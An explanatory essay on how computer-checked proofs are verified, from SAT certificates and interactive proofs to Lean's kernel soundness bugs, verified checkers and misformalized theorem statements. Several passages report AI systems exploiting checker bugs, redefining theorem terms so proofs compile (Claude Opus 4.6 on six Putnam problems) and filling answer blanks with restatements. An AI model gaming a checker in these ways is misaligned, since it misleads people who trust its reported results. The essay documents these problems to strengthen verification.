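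A second team rebuilt this proof and checked it with a checker that had been formally proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that finding the proof again took 508 days of processor time, spread over a million separate cases. Another program then spent 871 days adding detail to make the proof easier to check, which more than doubled its size to 389 terabytes. Nobody had to trust that program, since any mistake it made could only have led the checker to reject the result. The final check took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as the solving.

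The certificates from the recheck of Lam's problem fill about 121 terabytes. Checking them took 33,000 hours of processor time, compared with about 15,000 to solve the main part of the problem. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), an earlier part of the project, produced about another terabyte of certificates. Some problems need much less. Bright gives the example of proving that any 28 people include three who all know each other or eight who are all strangers to each other. That certificate takes up about 6 gigabytes, and checking it took six hours.

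A checker is worth having even when it is slower than the solver, because it is much simpler. A modern solver uses many shortcuts that make it fast but are easy to get wrong. The checker's rules fit on about a page, so people can examine them closely or even prove the checker correct. Proof assistants rely on a small kernel for the same reason.

Checkers have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports defects in two widely used ones, drat-trim and lrat-trim, as well as a subtler problem with a new solver called Sundance. Users can tell a solver to add a condition temporarily and remove it later. Sundance ignored these commands and combined all the conditions. Its certificate could therefore be a valid proof that the wrong formula has no solution, so the checker has to read the user's original question directly.

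The translation into logic is a similar weak point. Anyone can see that the two conditions for each triple are correct, but the formulas for Lam's problem depend on clever arguments about symmetry and on older theorems that have no formal proof. Bright and colleagues acknowledge that the reader must trust these. According to them, the Pythagorean triples result has had a formal proof based on its SAT translation since 2018, but Lam's problem still needs one.

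### A second run or a certificate for Mersenne numbers

For years the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) checked each result by running the Lucas–Lehmer test twice and comparing the last 64 binary digits of the final remainders. This doubled the computation needed for each result.

Since 2020, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search has mostly used a test that comes with a certificate. The computer starts from 3 and squares it p times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2^p − 1. If 2^p − 1 is prime, the last remainder is 9. For 2047, where p is 11, the eleventh squaring leaves 929, so the number is not prime.

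A checker can verify a long chain of squarings without redoing it. For example, the first four squarings for 2047, starting from 3, leave remainders of 9, 81, 420 and 358. The volunteer's computer sends the last value, 358, and the middle one, 81. The checker now has two shorter claims to check, that squaring 3 twice gives 81 and that squaring 81 twice gives 358. It merges them into one with a random number, say 3. It raises the first claim's starting value to the power 3 and multiplies the result by the second claim's starting value, so 3³ × 81, which leaves 140. It does the same with the end values, and 81³ × 358 leaves 1557. If both claims are true, squaring 140 twice must give 1557, and it does, because 140² leaves 1177 and 1177² leaves 1557. If the volunteer's computer had wrongly sent 359 as the last value, the merged end value would have been 778 and the check would have failed.

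The checker has done two squarings instead of four, plus a little extra work. It can keep halving the merged claim in the same way. After eight halvings, checking a test with 100 million squarings takes about 390,000 squarings, or 0.4% of the work. An accidental error has almost no chance of surviving, since it would have to cancel out for a random number that nobody chose in advance.

Comparing two full runs doesn't help if the same bug affects both. The certificate lets a different and much shorter calculation check the result directly. However, the certificate verifies only the squarings, and a few non-primes also leave a last remainder of 9, so a possible new prime still needs the repeated Lucas–Lehmer tests. For nearly all the numbers tested, the last remainder isn't 9, and a certificate is enough.

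### Questioning a powerful source

The source couldn't prepare for the random number in the Mersenne check. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, developed a general theory of checking claims with unpredictable questions, called interactive proofs. A checker with limited computing power uses random choices to question a source that may have unlimited computing power and may give false answers. An honest source can always convince the checker of a true claim, but no source, whatever it answers, has more than a very small probability of convincing the checker of a false one.

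For a few years it was unclear how much a checker could learn this way. Then, around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a source could convince a checker that a formula has no solution, without the enormous certificates that SAT solvers produce.

Their method works even on a tiny example. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has one solution, with A false and B true, so a source that claims it has none is wrong.

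The checker first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A or B" becomes A + B − AB, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "and" becomes multiplication. The formula is then (A + B − AB)(1 − A), which equals 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting. The source is therefore claiming that the values for the four settings add up to 0, when they actually add up to 1. The checker could add up four values itself, but a formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 settings, so the checker asks questions that would also work for a formula of that size.

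It begins by asking the source to leave A as a variable, add up the values for B = 0 and B = 1, and send the result as an expression in A. The correct expression is 1 − A², which is 1 when A is 0 and 0 when A is 1. These add up to 1, not the claimed 0, so to pass this check the source has to send a false expression whose two values add up to 0. Suppose it sends 0.

The checker now picks a random number for A from 0 to 999,999, say 5. Although 5 isn't a truth value, the arithmetic still works. The source's claim implies a total of 0 when A is 5, but the true total is −24.

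Next, the checker asks for an expression in B with A set to 5. The correct expression is 16B − 20, whose values for B = 0 and B = 1 add up to −24. The source needs them to add up to 0, so it has to give another false expression, perhaps 16B − 8. The checker picks another random number, say 3, for B, and the source's expression gives 40. The checker then works out the original formula with A = 5 and B = 3 and gets (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 5) = 28, which shows that the source has been giving false answers.

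A false answer can pass the check only if the source gives a false expression that equals the true one at the checker's random number. In this example, the expressions in A go no higher than squares, so two different ones can be equal for at most two values of A. The expressions in B are simpler, and two different ones can be equal for at most one value of B. The chance that a false answer passes is therefore at most 3 in a million. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the checker asks 1,000 questions, does one calculation with the original formula, and picks its random numbers from a larger range to keep the risk small.

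The source has to do much more work. For a large formula, even an honest source may have to add up more values than any real computer could. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long it takes, but the source can need just as much computing power for those problems. Practical systems use related methods for calculations that a computer has actually carried out.

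The small probability that a false answer passes the check by luck doesn't account for mistakes in the checker's own software, which may be far more likely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four sets of tools for zero-knowledge proofs, a related kind of proof, by feeding them false data. It found 13 bugs, seven of which could let a false claim through.

Better software would remove that risk but not the element of chance. If the checker made no random choices, the source could work out every question and write down the whole conversation in advance. That text would be an ordinary certificate, which anyone could check alone. Most researchers believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a weak checker must accept a small chance of error to be convinced about those formulas.

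## Proof assistants: what is trusted and how it has failed

A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof and makes no random choices, so if it accepts a proof of something false, the cause is a fault in its logic, its software or the machine it runs on. For years people rarely found such faults in Lean, but in the summer of 2026 AI models helped them find a series of them. At the time, mathematicians were starting to rely on Lean for proofs that nobody had read.

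### The kernel and the programs around it

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that 2047 is not prime. They can call a tactic, which is a program that looks for a proof. The tactic can search for factors by any method, or send the question to a language model, but it has to end by giving the kernel a complete proof. If a bug makes the tactic supply a wrong factor, the kernel rejects the proof. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it can't establish anything false as long as the kernel works. SAT solvers and their checkers divide the work the same way, but a kernel has to handle proofs from any part of mathematics.

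Proof assistants differ in how much of a proof they keep after checking it. Isabelle and HOL Light follow a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which a theorem is a kind of data that only the kernel can create. For example, a kernel function might take the theorems "A" and "if A, then B" and return the theorem "B". The system can then discard the steps. Lean and Rocq keep the whole proof as an object, so that another program can check it later.

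One false theorem would make any of these systems untrustworthy, because every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, if a user could prove that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 2047 would give 0 = 2047, and multiplying by 2 would give 0 = 2. Then 2047 would equal 2 and would therefore be prime. Lean includes a statement called False, which should have no proof, and people looking for soundness bugs usually try to prove it.

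Anyone who accepts a kernel's verdict is relying on the logic, the kernel's code, the software underneath that code, and the hardware.

Lean's logic is a type theory. Every object has a type, such as "whole number", and using an object where its type doesn't fit is a syntax error. Hales explains that this rule blocks Russell's paradox. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro comparing Lean's kind of logic with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, shows that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if ZFC with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added is also free of them. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer connection, that Lean's logic and this extended set theory establish exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who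 already accepts the extended set theory has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such questions.

The software underneath the kernel includes a compiler and Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory and very large numbers. In April 2026 an AI agent tested a file-compression program that other agents had written and proved correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the proved code but exposed one in the runtime, which every Lean proof relies on. Lean also uses a library called GMP for large-number arithmetic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) says that Lean has required a recent version of GMP since September 2026, because bugs in older versions could lead to a wrong verdict in rare cases. Hardware faults are easier to deal with than these software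 bugs, since people can run the check again on another machine.

### Four checks, from blue marks to comparator

The Lean Language Reference describes four ways to check a proof, each stricter than the one before.

The first way to check a Lean proof is to look for the blue check marks beside the theorem. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of this statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This rules out gaps in the proof itself and accidental errors by tactics. But a user can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a proof, and the check marks still appear beside a theorem that relies on an earlier result whose proof is "sorry".

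The second check catches this by printing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through earlier results. The list should contain at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, without giving a rule for the choice. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, much as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock. A "sorry" anywhere in the chain adds an axiom to the list, and so does any extra assumption.

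The list also shows whether a proof used a shortcut. Lean can run a long calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the result without checking each step. This is much faster, but the user then has to trust the compiler too, and Lean records each such calculation as an axiom. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security firm Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of a function for cutting out a piece of text gave a different result from the function's definition in Lean when the inputs were extreme. The two results contradict each other, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses the contradiction to make Lean accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's theorem. The kernel had no bug, and anyone who printed the axioms would have seen a fourth one, for the compiled calculation.

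The third check deals with theorems that never reached the kernel. Tactics run in the same process as the kernel and can alter the same memory, so a tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, either through a bug or because its author wanted to cheat. To catch this, lean4checker reads the proofs Lean has saved on disk and passes each one through the kernel. But it doesn't verify the format of the saved files, so a skilled attacker could craft files that defeat it. A malicious project could even take over the user's computer while Lean is building the project, which would make any later check on that computer unreliable.

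The fourth check, comparator, is for proofs that may be malicious. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which contains the statement of the theorem and "sorry" where the proof should be. The other party submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds this file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what the code can reach, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then checks three things:

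- the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge exactly;
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms;
- every kernel that the user has chosen accepts the proof.

In its strictest setting, comparator uses several kernels. Lean now comes with the official kernel, the independently written nanoda and lean4lean, and con-leche and con-ron, which have their own correctness proofs. A bug in one kernel then does no harm unless the others share it or have bugs that the same proof can exploit. The user still has to trust the logic, comparator's code and the sandbox, and the challenge itself may contain a mistake.

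The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so much of the new mathematics of 2026 needs the fourth check. Blue marks in a screenshot are weak evidence that such a proof is correct.

### Soundness bugs in three proof assistants

Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have all had soundness bugs. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle rejected directly circular definitions but missed circular definitions that went through a type. For example, it allowed a type T containing only "true" and a truth value c, with c defined as true if T has more than one member and false otherwise. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

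Paulson traces a number of soundness bugs in Rocq to the kernel's handling of recursive functions, which call themselves. A proof assistant must check that such functions eventually stop. If a kernel accepted a function with f(0) = f(0) + 1, a user could subtract f(0) from both sides and get 0 = 1. The test for stopping is complicated and easy to get wrong. Matthieu Sozeau, one of Rocq's developers, and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it.

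Lean had a better record until AI models became good at finding bugs. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the kernel failed to check one kind of definition for variables that nothing had introduced, as if someone could define N as x + 1 without specifying x. A malicious program could use this to get a proof of False accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to do so. Comparator keeps such programs away from the kernel, so the bug didn't affect it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

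Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then went through the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. He found mistakes that took six fixes, at least three of which were for soundness bugs. In the worst one, the kernel failed to recognise a disguised form of the type that Lean reserves for statements, which follow different rules from data such as numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs that the August release fixed, including Hulin's and the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Two of the five could get past comparator if it ran only the official kernel.

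The September release fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Selsam had found them with OpenAI's internal models. They are useful for judging how much a second kernel helps, because each behaved differently.

The first was in how the kernel stored comparison results. If it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it also recorded that A equals C. This is correct for real equality, but the kernel's test misses some equalities, so whether it treated A and C as equal depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A carefully built input could exploit that. An OpenAI agent produced two such exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

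In the second, the kernel sometimes couldn't determine whether an expression was a statement. It should have rejected the expression, but it treated it as not being a statement and skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted this false proof too. Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

The third was in the runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could push the counter past its maximum. Lean could then free memory that it was still using, and a skilled attacker could turn this into a proof of False. Kernels written in Lean use this runtime, but Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't, so it wasn't affected.

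Nanoda would have stopped two of these three attacks, and it caught everything Selsam had found before them. Its agreement with the official kernel is therefore valuable, but much less so than multiplying two tiny error rates would suggest. Selsam was attacking the official kernel, and someone who wanted to defeat both kernels could combine a bug in each, as the Collatz disproof did.

These bugs don't show how often ordinary proofs are wrong. The three in the September release all needed a deliberately constructed input, and according to the release notes, they matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who check only their own work. The worry is AI systems that search for anything Lean will accept. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but he and his colleagues thought the risk serious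 enough to rebuild much of Lean's checking.

### Whether kernels should be smaller

Paulson thinks the trouble starts with how much Lean's kernel has to do. He helped develop Isabelle and belongs to a tradition of assuming as little as possible and deriving the rest.

His main example is inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A whole number, for instance, is either zero or the next number after another whole number. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such definitions, including awkward "nested" ones, such as a family tree in which each person comes with a list of smaller family trees. The code for these rules contained the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Isabelle handles inductive types outside the kernel, using ordinary theorems. Developers start from sets and functions, construct the type they want, and prove that it has the right properties.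 The work is tedious (Paulson compares it to breaking rocks), but a mistake in it can only make a proof fail, not introduce a contradiction.

He also objects to keeping whole proofs, which take up a great deal of memory. Keeping them is supposed to let an independent checker recheck them, but when he wrote at the end of July, he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that it doesn't start either. He thinks people who care most about soundness should use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light whose implementation has been proved correct.

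Two days later Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defended its design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), which doesn't mention Paulson. He points out that the July bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. He also gives a reason for storing proofs that is missing from Paulson's account. A stored proof can be sent to a kernel running in a separate process, where the program that wrote the proof can't interfere with the kernel. This matters when the program's author may be hostile. Some people had suggested limiting what user-written code can do in Lean, but de Moura replies that an attacker could get round such limits by writing the saved files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own.

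He also reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam had found up to then. This partly answers Paulson's complaint. But the false proofs came from someone testing the kernel, and it is still hard to find a case where an independent checker caught an error in a proof whose author believed it.

Paulson is right that the size of the kernel matters, since several of the bugs were in features that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. But as de Moura points out, a small kernel doesn't help much if hostile code can tamper with it. A system can have both a small kernel and stored proofs, and Lean seems to be heading that way. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, has written a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, with ordinary Lean proofs that the results follow the right rules. Other developers are simplifying the kernel's rules and writing simpler kernels.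 The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that now has 36 checkers, keeps past exploits as tests for them.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Using more checkers makes it less likely that a false proof passes all of them, but doesn't rule it out. Breitner and others wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

Mario Carneiro worked for years on lean4lean, a kernel for Lean that is itself written in Lean. Because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, he can state and prove theorems about the kernel's own code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives this as a reason for choosing Lean over languages such as Rust. In the published version of the paper, Carneiro reports proofs that parts of the kernel are correct, and one soundness bug that he found and fixed during the work.

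The finished parts didn't include inductive types. Carneiro had modelled the code for them closely on the official kernel, and it contained the same bug that the Collatz disproof exploited. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to prove that code correct. By December there were rumours that AI had completed the theory behind the proof, but nobody had published it.

At the end of July, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of mathlib, Lean's shared library, but justifying every step made it too slow. His next attempt, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every run in advance. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision, and Lean has included con-leche since October.

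In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Con-leche's correctness proof matches each type with a set and each object with a member of the right set. The type False corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would correspond to a member of a set that has none. Con-leche therefore can't accept one, provided that the set theory behind the argument is free of contradictions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds and uses about 30% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel.

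The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and that kernel has had soundness bugs. Such a bug would matter only if the proof used it. That would be very unlikely for a proof written by a person, but it is somewhat harder to dismiss for a long proof written by an AI system. However, the other kernels can check the same proof, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

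The proof also leaves out the compiler and runtime needed to run con-leche's source code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron, and then to prove, with a tool called Aeneas, that con-ron follows con-leche's method. A fault in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, and one in Rust's could affect con-ron, but the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault.

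### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools were a few weeks old when Levent Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking it the same day with Claude's help. Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives his results in roughly the order of the four checks.

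All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors by the late afternoon, British time. The main theorem used only the three standard axioms, and the copy of mathlib was identical to the official one. Within two hours, the official kernel had rechecked and accepted every file from disk. Sutherland then exported the proof as a single file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted its roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 threads, and confirmed that the statement matched the one in mathlib.

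Two other results don't count against the proof, because a checker that stops early or declines a proof has not found an error in it, just as a solver that returns "unknown" has not returned "no". Lean4lean stopped on five of the files because it reached its limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined to check the proof at all, because it contains a kind of inductive type that they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

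By the next day several more checkers, including con-ron, had accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the result.

That confidence seems justified. For the kernels to be wrong, an error in the proof would have to get past several programs written in different languages by different authors, two of which have been proved unable to let such an error through. The chance of a common fault is hard to estimate, but an accidental one of this kind would be extraordinary. The remaining doubts are about the logic, which no number of kernels can test, and about whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis that mathematicians had in mind.

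Checks like these may become harder to organise. Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof. De Moura mentions a Lean project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that the current method of exporting a whole proof to other kernels won't work at that size.

### Gödel's and Löb's limits

Con-leche's guarantee depends on the assumption that a certain set theory is consistent, meaning that it has no contradictions. A proof without that assumption would be better, but Lean can't provide one because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs.

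Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a number. "This system has no proof of 0 = 1" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which the system can express. He also constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system has no proof of G".

1. Suppose the system had a proof of G. Checking a given proof is only a calculation, so the system could also prove "this system has a proof of G". That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent.
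2. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G.
3. The system can reproduce this reasoning, and so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then it has no proof of G", which amounts to "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would have a proof of G. By step 2, it would then be inconsistent.

Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. It would be useful if a proof assistant could prove, for each statement P, "if this system proves P, then P is true". Löb showed that a system can prove this about P only if it can already prove P.

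Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system proves "if this system proves P, then P is true". If we add "P is false" as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that the original system doesn't prove P. But if the original system doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system can prove that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that "P is false" contradicts the original axioms. The original system can therefore prove P.

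A system that could prove its own soundness could prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1. Any system that proves itself sound is therefore unsound, so a Lean proof that everything Lean can prove is true would be a reason to stop using Lean.

This is why con-leche's proof needs an outside assumption. A checker that covers all of Lean's logic accepts a proof of False if that logic contains a contradiction. Proving in Lean, with no assumptions, that the checker never does this would also prove that Lean is consistent. Sozeau and his colleagues faced the same obstacle when they verified a checker for most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq, and had to assume that every calculation in that logic ends, which Rocq can't prove about itself.

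A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, if there is an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it, then the set theory that matches Lean's logic is consistent. But someone who doubts the weaker theory has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one, and proving the stronger one consistent takes a still stronger theory. People therefore always accept the last theory in the chain for reasons other than a consistency proof.

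Even so, it helps to replace trust in a program with trust in a set theory. A kernel has thousands of lines of code, and developers change it every month. The axioms of ZFC fit on a page and have stayed the same for about a century. Nobody has found a contradiction in them, although many mathematicians have worked with them and some have looked for one. This is evidence from checked cases, with the usual weaknesses. Mathematicians have used inaccessible cardinals less, but set theorists have studied them for about as long. The AI models that broke Lean's kernel in 2026 found errors in the code, not a contradiction in the logic.

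Consistency also doesn't guarantee that what a system proves is true. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem arithmetic can't refute that axiom. But the axiom is false, so the new system proves a false statement.

For some statements, a valid Lean proof guarantees truth as long as Lean's logic is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. If it were false, some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and Lean could prove this by trying every pair of smaller primes. That would contradict any Lean proof of the conjecture. The same holds for the Riemann hypothesis, because a finite calculation could refute it if it were false. It doesn't hold for the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which no finite calculation could refute. Anyone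 who accepts a Lean proof of that claim has to believe that Lean's axioms are true of the whole numbers, not only that they are consistent.

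## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean gives no error message, because the two lines only define a statement, and a false statement can still be well formed. People would discover the mistake when they tried to prove the statement and couldn't. A correct version also requires a, b and c to be greater than 0. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the statement that Anthropic's system proved, which includes this condition.

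A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, which is fairly harmless because nobody can then prove the statement by accident. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the more dangerous kind from its collection of research problems written in Lean. A definition was supposed to mean that every coefficient of a polynomial is odd. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, so x + 1 has coefficient 0 for x², x³ and so on. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem beginning "if every coefficient is odd" would then be true because it never applied to anything, and a kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

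### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard suggests asking four questions about a Lean project, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can mostly handle the last three. The third matters because a submission can keep the wording of a theorem and change what the words mean. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 tried 244 competition problems in a preliminary test, six proofs compiled only because the model had redefined something in the theorem. In Lean, comparator catches such changes.

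Answering the first question takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how much the answer can differ from the answers to the other three. In November 2026 the site, which AI models write, checked its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but AI agents comparing the files with the site's pages found 13 claims that went beyond what the files prove.

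Buzzard found a larger gap in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. Still, for someone who knows only that one of these theorems "comes with Lean code", the chance that the code leaves out the main result is about 13%.

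Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, many of the papers still hadn't been checked against all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A Lean user can spot the mistake in the Fermat example quickly because it involves only ordinary arithmetic. Other theorems use concepts that mathlib doesn't define yet. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses over 10,000 lines of code in addition to mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could change what the formal statement means.

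The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

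Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, tried to write formal statements of the main results of recent papers in that journal. They judged that 30 of the 207 papers needed definitions that would take a major research project to write. In ten months the team, which included Buzzard, wrote statements for 50 papers, mostly the easier ones. Many new theorems therefore have no short formal statement for a referee to read.

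### Answers that win on a technicality

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the formal statement has a blank for the solver to fill in. In an example from the documentation in Lean's *Comparator*, a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver has to prove that the hypothesis is true if and only if the statement in the blank is true. Whoever set the challenge expects "True" or "False" in the blank, and either would require settling the hypothesis.

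But the solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank. It then only has to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which takes one line. The proof is valid, so checking it with a second kernel won't catch the problem. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a blank.

The same trick works with numbers. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property can answer "the smallest number with that property". A judge could require digits, but many problems ask for a formula, and it is hard to write a rule that separates a real answer from a restatement of the question.

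The kind of number a solver enters as an answer can change what the formal statement means. Firsching and colleagues give the example 1/2 × 2 = ?, where the question mark is a blank that can hold any kind of number. If the solver enters a natural number, Lean uses whole-number division, which rounds 1/2 down to 0, so 0 is correct. If the solver enters a fraction, 1 is correct. The collection now fixes the kind of number in advance. For yes-or-no problems, it has dropped the blank, and the solver has to prove either the statement or its negation.

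### How often formal statements are wrong

Researchers have for years tested AI provers on the 488 competition problems in miniF2F. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared each formal statement with its prose version and found discrepancies in more than half. Sixteen of the formal statements were impossible to prove, and many others were easier than the original problems, for example because they left out part of the question.

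PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, has also had corrections. *Maestro* (2026), which describes an AI prover, reports formal disproofs of two of its statements. One problem concerns an infinite sum f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. The solver must show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers). The formal version had "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2. Since f(1) adds up infinitely many 1s, and Lean gives such a sum the value 0, the result was 0, which is rational, and the statement was false. The two disproofs give only a lower limit on the number of errors, because a disproof can't expose a statement that is true but too easy.

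Automated searches have the same limitation. They can prove that a statement is false or that its conditions contradict each other, but not that it fails to capture the original's meaning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran checking programs on five collections and their variants. In the largest, FormalMath, the programs proved 141 faults in 5,560 problems.

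A fuller audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had minor changes that left them at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. Firsching and colleagues also classified 291 errors that contributors had fixed across the collection. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and about a third came from details of Lean, such as counting 0 as a natural number. Browning and colleagues put the number of fixes at 511, so the two papers evidently used different counting methods.

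Many of these problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, whose original statements can be unclear. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a version of his Problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues mention only that the formal statement had an unintended extra condition, which the proof didn't use. Both accounts may be right, since even without that condition the statement could still be weaker than Erdős intended. Attempts to formalize Problem 978 showed that the prose version lacked several conditions, and the website that lists the problems corrected it.

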